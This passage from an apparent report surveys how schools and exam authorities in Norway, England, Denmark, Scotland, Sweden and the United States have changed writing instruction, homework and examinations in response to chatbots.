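Even a good trial might find no effect, since 15 minutes a week is very little practice. That result would somewhat reassure parents who fear harm, but it wouldn't show what happens to a pupil who uses a chatbot for an hour every evening. Little is also known in Norway about how schools work with AI in practice, according to a report that ideas2evidence (2026) prepared for the directorate from interviews with school heads. The report was published in the same month as the government's announcement.

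## How writing lessons and examinations have changed

Rules about who may use a chatbot at school don't settle what pupils should write in lessons, or whether teachers can still set essays as homework. Schools and governments have dealt with these questions at three levels. The official curriculum is what the law or a syllabus requires. Guidance is advice that teachers can set aside. Practice is what teachers actually do, and they can change it within days.

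AI has had its largest effect on practice, at least in secondary schools, and has also led to much new guidance. Norway and England have revised their curricula or begun to, but mainly for other reasons.

### Curriculum changes in Norway and England

On 19 June 2026, the day Norway's prime minister announced his advice on AI, the education directorate told schools about a change to the curriculum. Under Utdanningsdirektoratet's *Læreplanendring om varsom bruk av digitale enheter på 1.-4. trinn* (2026), teachers in grades 1 to 4 (about 6 to 10 years old) have had to use digital devices with particular care since 1 August, and devices must not dominate teaching. Schools have to follow the curriculum but can depart from the advice on AI. The amendment doesn't mention AI, and it applies equally to spelling games, word processors and chatbots. Marti, Rønning and Johansen (2026) note in *Kunstig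 intelligens i skolen* that the Norwegian curriculum doesn't name AI, though they connect AI with several of its aims, such as critical thinking and judging sources.

Worried about reading, the education ministry (Kunnskapsdepartementet) proposed a legal duty to have printed teaching materials available up to grade 10 (about age 16) in *Forslag til endringer i opplæringsloven og privatskoleloven* (2026), dated the same day. It cited large falls in 15-year-olds' reading scores in 2018 and 2022, and a 2021 study in which Norwegian ten-year-olds reported the least enjoyment of reading in 65 countries. Pupils took all these tests before ChatGPT's release. Since 2022, the share of fifth-graders (about age 10) at the lowest level in national reading tests has risen by six percentage points, or about 3,400 pupils. AI might have contributed to that rise, but the ministry doesn't blame it. It cites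 research showing that pupils understand a text better on paper than on a screen.

Norway had spent nearly 20 years putting computers and tablets into classrooms, according to the AFP report *From screens in class to smart glasses, Norway rethinks new technologies* (The Express Tribune, 2026). One third-grade teacher got a written warning for putting the tablets away so that pupils who struggled with reading and writing could use pencil and paper. Oslo has now dropped its requirement that primary schools give every pupil a device.

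The amendment may change less than the headlines suggest. In an autumn 2024 survey that Kunnskapsdepartementet cites, 68% of school leaders said that pupils in grades 1 to 4 read longer texts mostly on paper, and only 3% said mostly on screens. The survey figures don't cover writing, and schools may use devices more for that. If teachers respond by having young children write more by hand, that would fit the research on handwriting lessons, although the ministry's evidence comes from studies of reading.

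The amendment could disadvantage some children. *Trenger barna skjerm på skolen?* (Kehayova, 2026) reports that Caroline Solem of the dyslexia association Dysleksi Norge is very worried, because pupils with dyslexia depend on screens to learn. She wants pupils to use both screens and paper. The amendment doesn't forbid dictation, but an eight-year-old may be reluctant to talk to a tablet when nobody else in the room is using one.

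England is changing its curriculum more slowly. The government-appointed panel for the Curriculum and Assessment Review published its final report, *Building a world-class curriculum for all*, in November 2025. Months earlier, Tes' *Curriculum review interim report* had described a concern of the panel's that the writing assessment at age 11 may not validly measure whether pupils can write fluently. This concern is about the assessment's design and would apply even without chatbots.

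The government accepted that much should change. The London Mathematical Society's *Curriculum and Assessment Review* (2025) lists a new secondary school framework for speaking, reading and writing in all subjects. AI will also enter the curriculum, according to The Independent's *AI to be added to curriculum in English schools amid education shakeup*. A BBC headline mentioned AI alongside mortgages, which suggests that pupils will learn about AI as a topic and that English lessons may not change much because of it.

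AQA, one of England's exam boards, says in its *Curriculum and Assessment Review final report* (2025) that teachers won't start teaching the revised qualifications until 2029, almost seven years after ChatGPT's release. Pupils start courses for GCSEs, the exams they take at about 16, when they are 14 or 15, so the first to take the revised ones were in their last year of primary school when the report came out.

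### Advice on teaching writing

The government has already changed its advice to primary schools in England. The Department for Education's *Writing framework* (2025) recommends teaching handwriting and spelling from the reception year (age 4 or 5), so that both become automatic and leave working memory free for composition. Until that happens, it recommends that children compose aloud. It also advises teachers not to expect long texts before pupils can spell and build sentences, and not to focus too heavily on test preparation.

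AI was not the reason for this advice. In her foreword, the education secretary, Bridget Phillipson, cites the review's concern that current teaching can hold children back from writing fluently (Department for Education). The closest remark to a concern about technology is in the Department for Education's *New phonics-inspired framework to boost standards for children* (2025), which says the next generation should be as good with a pen as they are at posting on TikTok.

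Even so, the framework bears on whether children still need to master transcription now that AI can do it. Fuster Rabella would let software take over transcription, while the English officials want children to practise it until it takes no effort. Their advice also happens to leave little room for chatbots, because a six-year-old has no reason to consult one when saying a sentence aloud and then writing it by hand in class.

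In Tes' *What the writing framework gets wrong about writing* (2025), Debra Myhill, a writing researcher at the University of Exeter, calls the department's guidance "a very Victorian framework" and says one could almost imagine children practising transcription on slates. Her criticism has some force, since under the framework schools should concentrate on transcription and sentences first and add broader writing skills gradually. A child could spend several years on sentences and rarely write anything for a reader. But the department also wants pupils to compose orally from the beginning, which Victorian classes did much less. Schools Week reported at the time that the department would soon change the framework again.

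Denmark's advice, by contrast, exists because of AI. When Undervisningsministeriet published its seven recommendations in June 2025, it noted that most schools were already using the technology. Only two of the seven concern what happens in lessons, namely using AI where it makes educational sense and talking with pupils about how and when to use it. The other five are about running a school:

- Agree on a common approach to AI.
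- Use products that comply with data protection law.
- Let staff discuss what works and what doesn't.
- Train teachers.
- Tell parents what the school is doing.

The law on what Danish schools teach did not change. Eurydice reported in November 2025 that Denmark had no national guidelines on integrating AI into lessons, and that each school's board approves its teaching materials.

The recommendations come with a writing exercise for Danish lessons in grades 6 to 9 (about 12 to 16 years old). Pupils ask a chatbot for a text for a real situation, then add more and more detail about who is writing, to whom and why. The chatbot's replies serve as model texts. The table follows the ministry's introduction for teachers and uses an invented letter about a skate park.

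| What the pupils do | In the skate park letter |
|---|---|
| Ask for a text with few details | "Write a letter about a skate park." |
| Add the sender and the recipient | The letter now comes from a 13-year-old and goes to the town council |
| Add the intention and purpose | The council refused last year because of the cost, and the writer wants it to think again |
| Compare the model texts | Which version mentions money? Which sentences could be in any letter? |
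| Work through several drafts of one text | Move the answer about cost to the beginning |
| Reflect on the use of AI | What did the chatbot add, and what could it not know about the town? |

This can show pupils how much a text depends on its reader, which is hard to teach from a single model letter. They also learn to recognise typical chatbot writing. Whether they become better writers depends mostly on whether they then put the model texts away and write their own letter, or keep editing the chatbot's third version.

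The November 2026 guidelines keep generative AI out of schoolwork before grade 7, so part of this advice is already out of date. The sixth-graders would have to do the exercise with printed texts. A science exercise in the same document no longer fits the guidelines at all, because it has pupils in grades 3 to 6 (about 9 to 13 years old) use AI to improve their explanations of things like the water cycle.

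American English teachers now have similar advice from their own profession. Klein (2026), in *English Class Faces an AI Shakeup. A New Guide Helps Teachers Respond*, describes a draft guide by the National Council of Teachers of English. The council has asked teachers to comment on it, and its president, Antero Garcia, says that it is neither for nor against AI. It suggests that:

- Pupils and teachers write prompts together and discuss why different prompts get different replies.
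- Pupils compare a text by AI with one by a person on the same topic, and ask what the AI left out.
- Pupils look up the websites and authors that a chatbot cites, to see whether they exist and whether the chatbot described them correctly.
- Teachers set a clear class rule on AI in writing assignments, show pupils how to cite it, and say when they have used it themselves.

The first three could be lessons in reading and research as much as in AI. A class that compares two essays on *The Grapes of Wrath* has to read both closely, and pupils would have gained from doing this with two human-written essays before 2022. Neither the Danish exercise nor the American guide comes with a test of whether pupils write better afterwards.

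### Teachers move writing into the classroom

The New York Times reporter Dana Goldstein asked American educators how AI was changing their writing lessons, and nearly 400 high school and college teachers replied. According to the extract in Ravitch (2026), almost all said they were deeply rethinking how to teach writing. Many had stopped setting take-home essays because they couldn't tell who had written them, and now had pupils write in class. Some set more personal responses to reading, which are harder to fake convincingly with AI. Academica Group's *How the education sector has rethought writing instruction* adds that teachers also used more presentations, and that some gave lessons on using AI ethically and critically.

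These teachers chose to reply, and those who had changed nothing had little reason to write to a newspaper, so "almost all" can't be taken as a figure for American schools. The article still gives a good picture of which changes teachers are making, because teachers in suburban districts, city charter schools and colleges reported the same ones.

*The end of homework?* (2026), a September article from the American education news organisation The 74, reports that teachers across the country are reassessing homework or giving it up. Its first example is Al Rabanera, who teaches mathematics in California to students short of the credits they need to graduate. He has watched them race through homework with ChatGPT and Gemini, and begins each new class by saying that he knows they use AI. A reporter selected the cases, so the article can't show how common the change is, and a mathematics class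 is only indirect evidence about essays.

Student surveys give teachers grounds for suspicion. Jacobs's *Teachers are giving up on at-home writing* cites figures from the research organisation RAND, in which 62% of students from middle school to college say they regularly use AI for homework and a third say they use it to draft or revise writing. RealClearBooks' *Classroom Cope* (2026) reports that regular use was 48% half a year earlier. Its conclusion that AI has made independent writing outside class impossible to assign goes too far, because about two-thirds of students don't report using AI to draft or revise. However, teachers can't tell which students use it this way.

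The Norwegian evidence is more systematic. Marti and colleagues interviewed 27 principals, eight from primary schools, ten from lower secondary and nine from upper secondary. They selected the principals from schools that had answered a national survey in autumn 2025, deliberately including schools that said they used AI in teaching (19), said they didn't (7) or weren't sure (1). The sample covers every region of the country but isn't statistically representative, and principals don't always know what happens in lessons. Some had said that their schools didn't use AI, but the interviews found some use in all 27.

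Almost all the secondary principals said that AI had changed how their teachers assess pupils, while the primary principals saw little change. In an earlier national survey, from autumn 2024, 76% of leaders in upper secondary schools thought AI had changed assessment, compared with 24% in primary and lower secondary schools combined.

The principals described two main changes, and most of their schools had made both. Teachers now base marks on a wider range of work, especially conversations in which pupils explain what they know. At one school, these conversations had become the most common form of assessment. When a text counts towards a mark, pupils increasingly write it under supervision, on paper or with little or no internet access. The principal of another school, a lower secondary, said teachers could no longer ask for a text on a given topic by Thursday.

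Schools that used AI actively and schools that hardly used it reported much the same changes. This suggests that pupils' access to AI at home matters more than school rules, so banning AI in lessons would probably not bring back the homework essay.

AI is only one cause of these changes. Norwegian regulations adopted in 2024 require schools to let pupils show their competence in several ways, and some principals had begun to vary assessment before chatbots became common. One said that the new regulations and the response to AI had gone "hand in hand". Another thought that home-written work had been losing value for some time and that AI had made the problem worse. AI probably sped up the move to oral assessment and caused most of the return to supervised writing, since the rule on variety does not require teachers to turn off the internet.

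### What replaces the take-home essay

Teachers who give up the take-home essay have several replacements, and each gives up something different.

| Replacement | What the teacher can be fairly sure of | What pupils practise less |
|---|---|---|
| Essay by hand in one lesson | The pupil wrote it | Research, longer texts, revising after a break |
| Essay on a locked-down laptop | The pupil wrote it | The same, though slow handwriters lose less |
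| Marks for notes and drafts | How the text developed, if pupils wrote it in class | Little, but the teacher has more to read |
| Conversation about the subject or a text | What the pupil understands | Writing |
| Criticism of a chatbot's draft | Whether the pupil can judge a text | Finding ideas, planning, starting from a blank page |

Cutler (2025), a high school history teacher in the United States, has pupils do all their substantial writing in class, either in blue books, the paper booklets American schools use for exams, or on Digiexam, a platform that locks down the computer and lets him watch them write. He used to believe in teaching the ethical use of AI in class, but changed his mind because he thinks a cheap tool that can replace the whole thinking process is no longer a support.

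A teacher writing in Education Week (2025) planned to return largely to pencil and paper because she didn't want to waste time or damage relationships trying to work out who had written what. She also wanted pupils to comment on one another's drafts, because pupils learn from giving comments too, and they lose that chance when a chatbot gives the feedback instead. This second reason would apply even if no pupil cheated.

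Getting students to write on paper again can be difficult. In Edutopia's *When Even the Best AI Detection Tools Fail, Return to Basics*, Sarah Said, an English teacher near Chicago, recalls a younger colleague who couldn't get students to do it despite her efforts. Said traces this to the pandemic, when schools came to rely on laptops and tablets. The difficulty therefore began before chatbots, though chatbots have made teachers keener to solve it.

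Other teachers keep AI in the lesson and change the task. In *The Day the Take-Home Essay Died*, Clark describes redesigning her assignments so that AI becomes her pupils' "cognitive sparring partner". Some Norwegian schools introduce AI in stages. At one lower secondary school, pupils mainly learn about AI and critical thinking in grade 8 (about age 13), then use AI more actively in grades 9 and 10.

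In a lesson where pupils criticise an AI draft, the teacher might hand out a chatbot's essay arguing that school should start later. The essay gives three reasons, but two are the same reason in different words. It also mentions a study without naming the researchers. The pupils find these problems, check whether the study exists, and mark the sentences that would fit an essay on any subject. Then they put the essay away and write the argument themselves.

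The last step is probably the most useful, but it is also the step a busy teacher is most likely to skip. A teenager who can spot a repeated reason in someone else's essay may still repeat one in their own. Pupils who only criticise do learn something about reading, and the adults in Lira's experiments learned to write better letters from good AI examples. The task has also become harder to set because current chatbots make fewer mistakes for a class to find. Teachers may need to ask a chatbot for a deliberately weak essay, or keep an old one.

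Conversations about a text can catch a pupil who doesn't understand their own essay, and they may suit pupils who talk better than they write. But they are poor evidence of writing ability, because a fifteen-year-old may explain the causes of a war very well and then write a muddled page about it. The Norwegian principals reported that written work in general now counts for less in assessment. This side effect is worrying because pupils have less reason to practise writing if their marks depend less on it. Kunnskapsdepartementet notes that Norway's national auditor warned in 2026 that alarmingly many pupils have weak basic skills in reading, writing and arithmetic.

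### Examinations

Examination rules are closer to law than to advice, and in some places they changed before the curriculum did. Denmark has the clearest rule, which bars pupils from using generative AI in the written and oral exams at the end of compulsory school (at about 15 or 16), and during preparation time if that work counts towards the assessment. The ban during preparation matters for oral exams because a pupil with twenty minutes to prepare could otherwise bring in a finished answer from a chatbot.

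Schools asked the ministry whether it made sense to teach with a tool that pupils can't use in the exam. It answered that AI can still help pupils learn, for example by commenting on their work or giving them practice in arguing, as long as teachers also prepare them to manage without it. This is reasonable in principle, but teachers can only know whether it works if they regularly have pupils write without AI during the year, and the Danish recommendations don't specify how often.

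Scotland has concentrated on coursework. The exam authority, SQA, has changed the conditions under which pupils produce the writing portfolio they submit for English qualifications. Because of those changes and a wider reform of qualifications, it then commissioned a review of research from 2013 to 2026 on how writing should be assessed, a question it called particularly pressing because of generative AI. The portfolio is worth protecting because it is one of the few exam tasks in which pupils can revise a text over weeks, but it is also the one a chatbot can most easily do.

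England had less coursework to replace because its pupils already took GCSE English language almost entirely as written exams. Schools began teaching the reformed course in 2015, so AI didn't cause that change. The government now plans to shorten GCSE exams by up to three hours per pupil on average, because a review found the current amount of exam time excessive.

Shorter exams in England leave less supervised time to see pupils write, and coursework can't easily make up the difference when a chatbot may have done it. The English Association, which represents teachers and scholars of English, acknowledges that AI poses a risk to coursework but argues that exams are not an effective way to assess much of the subject. It has a point, because an exam can't show how a pupil researches a question or improves a draft.

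Eurydice reported in October 2026 that Sweden will introduce digital national final exams that examiners grade centrally, as part of a new grading system that starts in 2028.

| System | Change | Stage | Part played by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark, end of compulsory school | No generative AI in exams or in preparation that counts | In force | The direct cause |
| Scotland, English portfolios | New conditions for producing the texts | Changed, with a review of methods | One concern among several |
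| England, GCSE | Less exam time | Planned; first teaching of new courses in 2029 | None in the cut, but a worry about coursework |
| Sweden, final exams | Central grading of national digital exams | Planned, with new grades from 2028 | Part of a grading reform |

### Whether pupils write better, and what they lose

None of these sources measured whether pupils write better after a school moves writing into class, marks drafts or replaces essays with conversations. Principals and teachers described their own decisions, and the exam rules are either too recent to have been evaluated or not yet in force. The best argument for supervised writing is indirect. Teachers know that the pupil wrote the text, and pupils who would have pasted in an answer have to do some composing. The exam losses among pupils in the Chinese county who rushed their homework suggest that doing the work themselves could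 matter a great deal.

The effect on how much pupils write depends on how honest the class was and how much lesson time the teacher gives up. For example, a teacher might replace an hour of essay homework every week for 12 weeks with one 45-minute writing lesson every fortnight.

| Invented class of 30, over 12 weeks | Essays at home | Essays in class |
|---|---|---|
| Writing time of an honest pupil | 12 hours | 4.5 hours |
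| Writing time of a pupil who pastes in AI answers | About 0 | 4.5 hours |
| Total for the class if 6 pupils paste | 288 hours | 135 hours |
| Total for the class if 20 pupils paste | 120 hours | 135 hours |

If a fifth of the class was cheating by pasting text, the change more than halves the amount the class writes, and the honest pupils bear the whole loss. The class as a whole writes more in school only when about two-thirds are pasting. A weekly lesson would lower that threshold to a little more than a quarter, but the time has to come from something else, such as reading.

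The table gives every hour equal weight, which overstates the value of homework. In class, a teacher can notice when a pupil stops after two lines and ask what comes next, while a pupil stuck at home may have only a chatbot to ask. Pupils with no quiet place to work at home also gain from writing at school.

The main loss is in longer texts. Jacobs quotes a description of what used to be the standard assignment, a thesis-driven research essay that students wrote in their own time. Gortmaker argues that replacing such essays with in-class writing loses a great deal, especially in the advanced writing that colleges teach. Eight-year-olds lose little, because they wrote mainly in school anyway. A seventeen-year-old who writes every essay in 45 minutes has no chance to return to it the next evening, find that the argument doesn't work, and start again.

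Timed essays also favour some pupils over others. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports Ronald Kellogg's conclusion that drafting a basic persuasive essay is as hard on the mind as digging a ditch is on the body. Writing one by hand in a single sitting is hardest for pupils who write slowly, spell badly or are working in a second language. Pupils with dyslexia would still need their dictation software in these lessons.

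Schools can keep setting longer essays by spreading the writing over several lessons. The teacher collects the drafts at the end of each one, and pupils think about the essay at home but write it at school. Four lessons of 45 minutes would give a sixteen-year-old three hours for one essay. The teacher could also read the drafts between lessons and see whether half the class has misunderstood the question. Norwegian principals already report that their teachers spend more time on assessment than before, so a school that wants this would have to give them fewer classes or less other marking.
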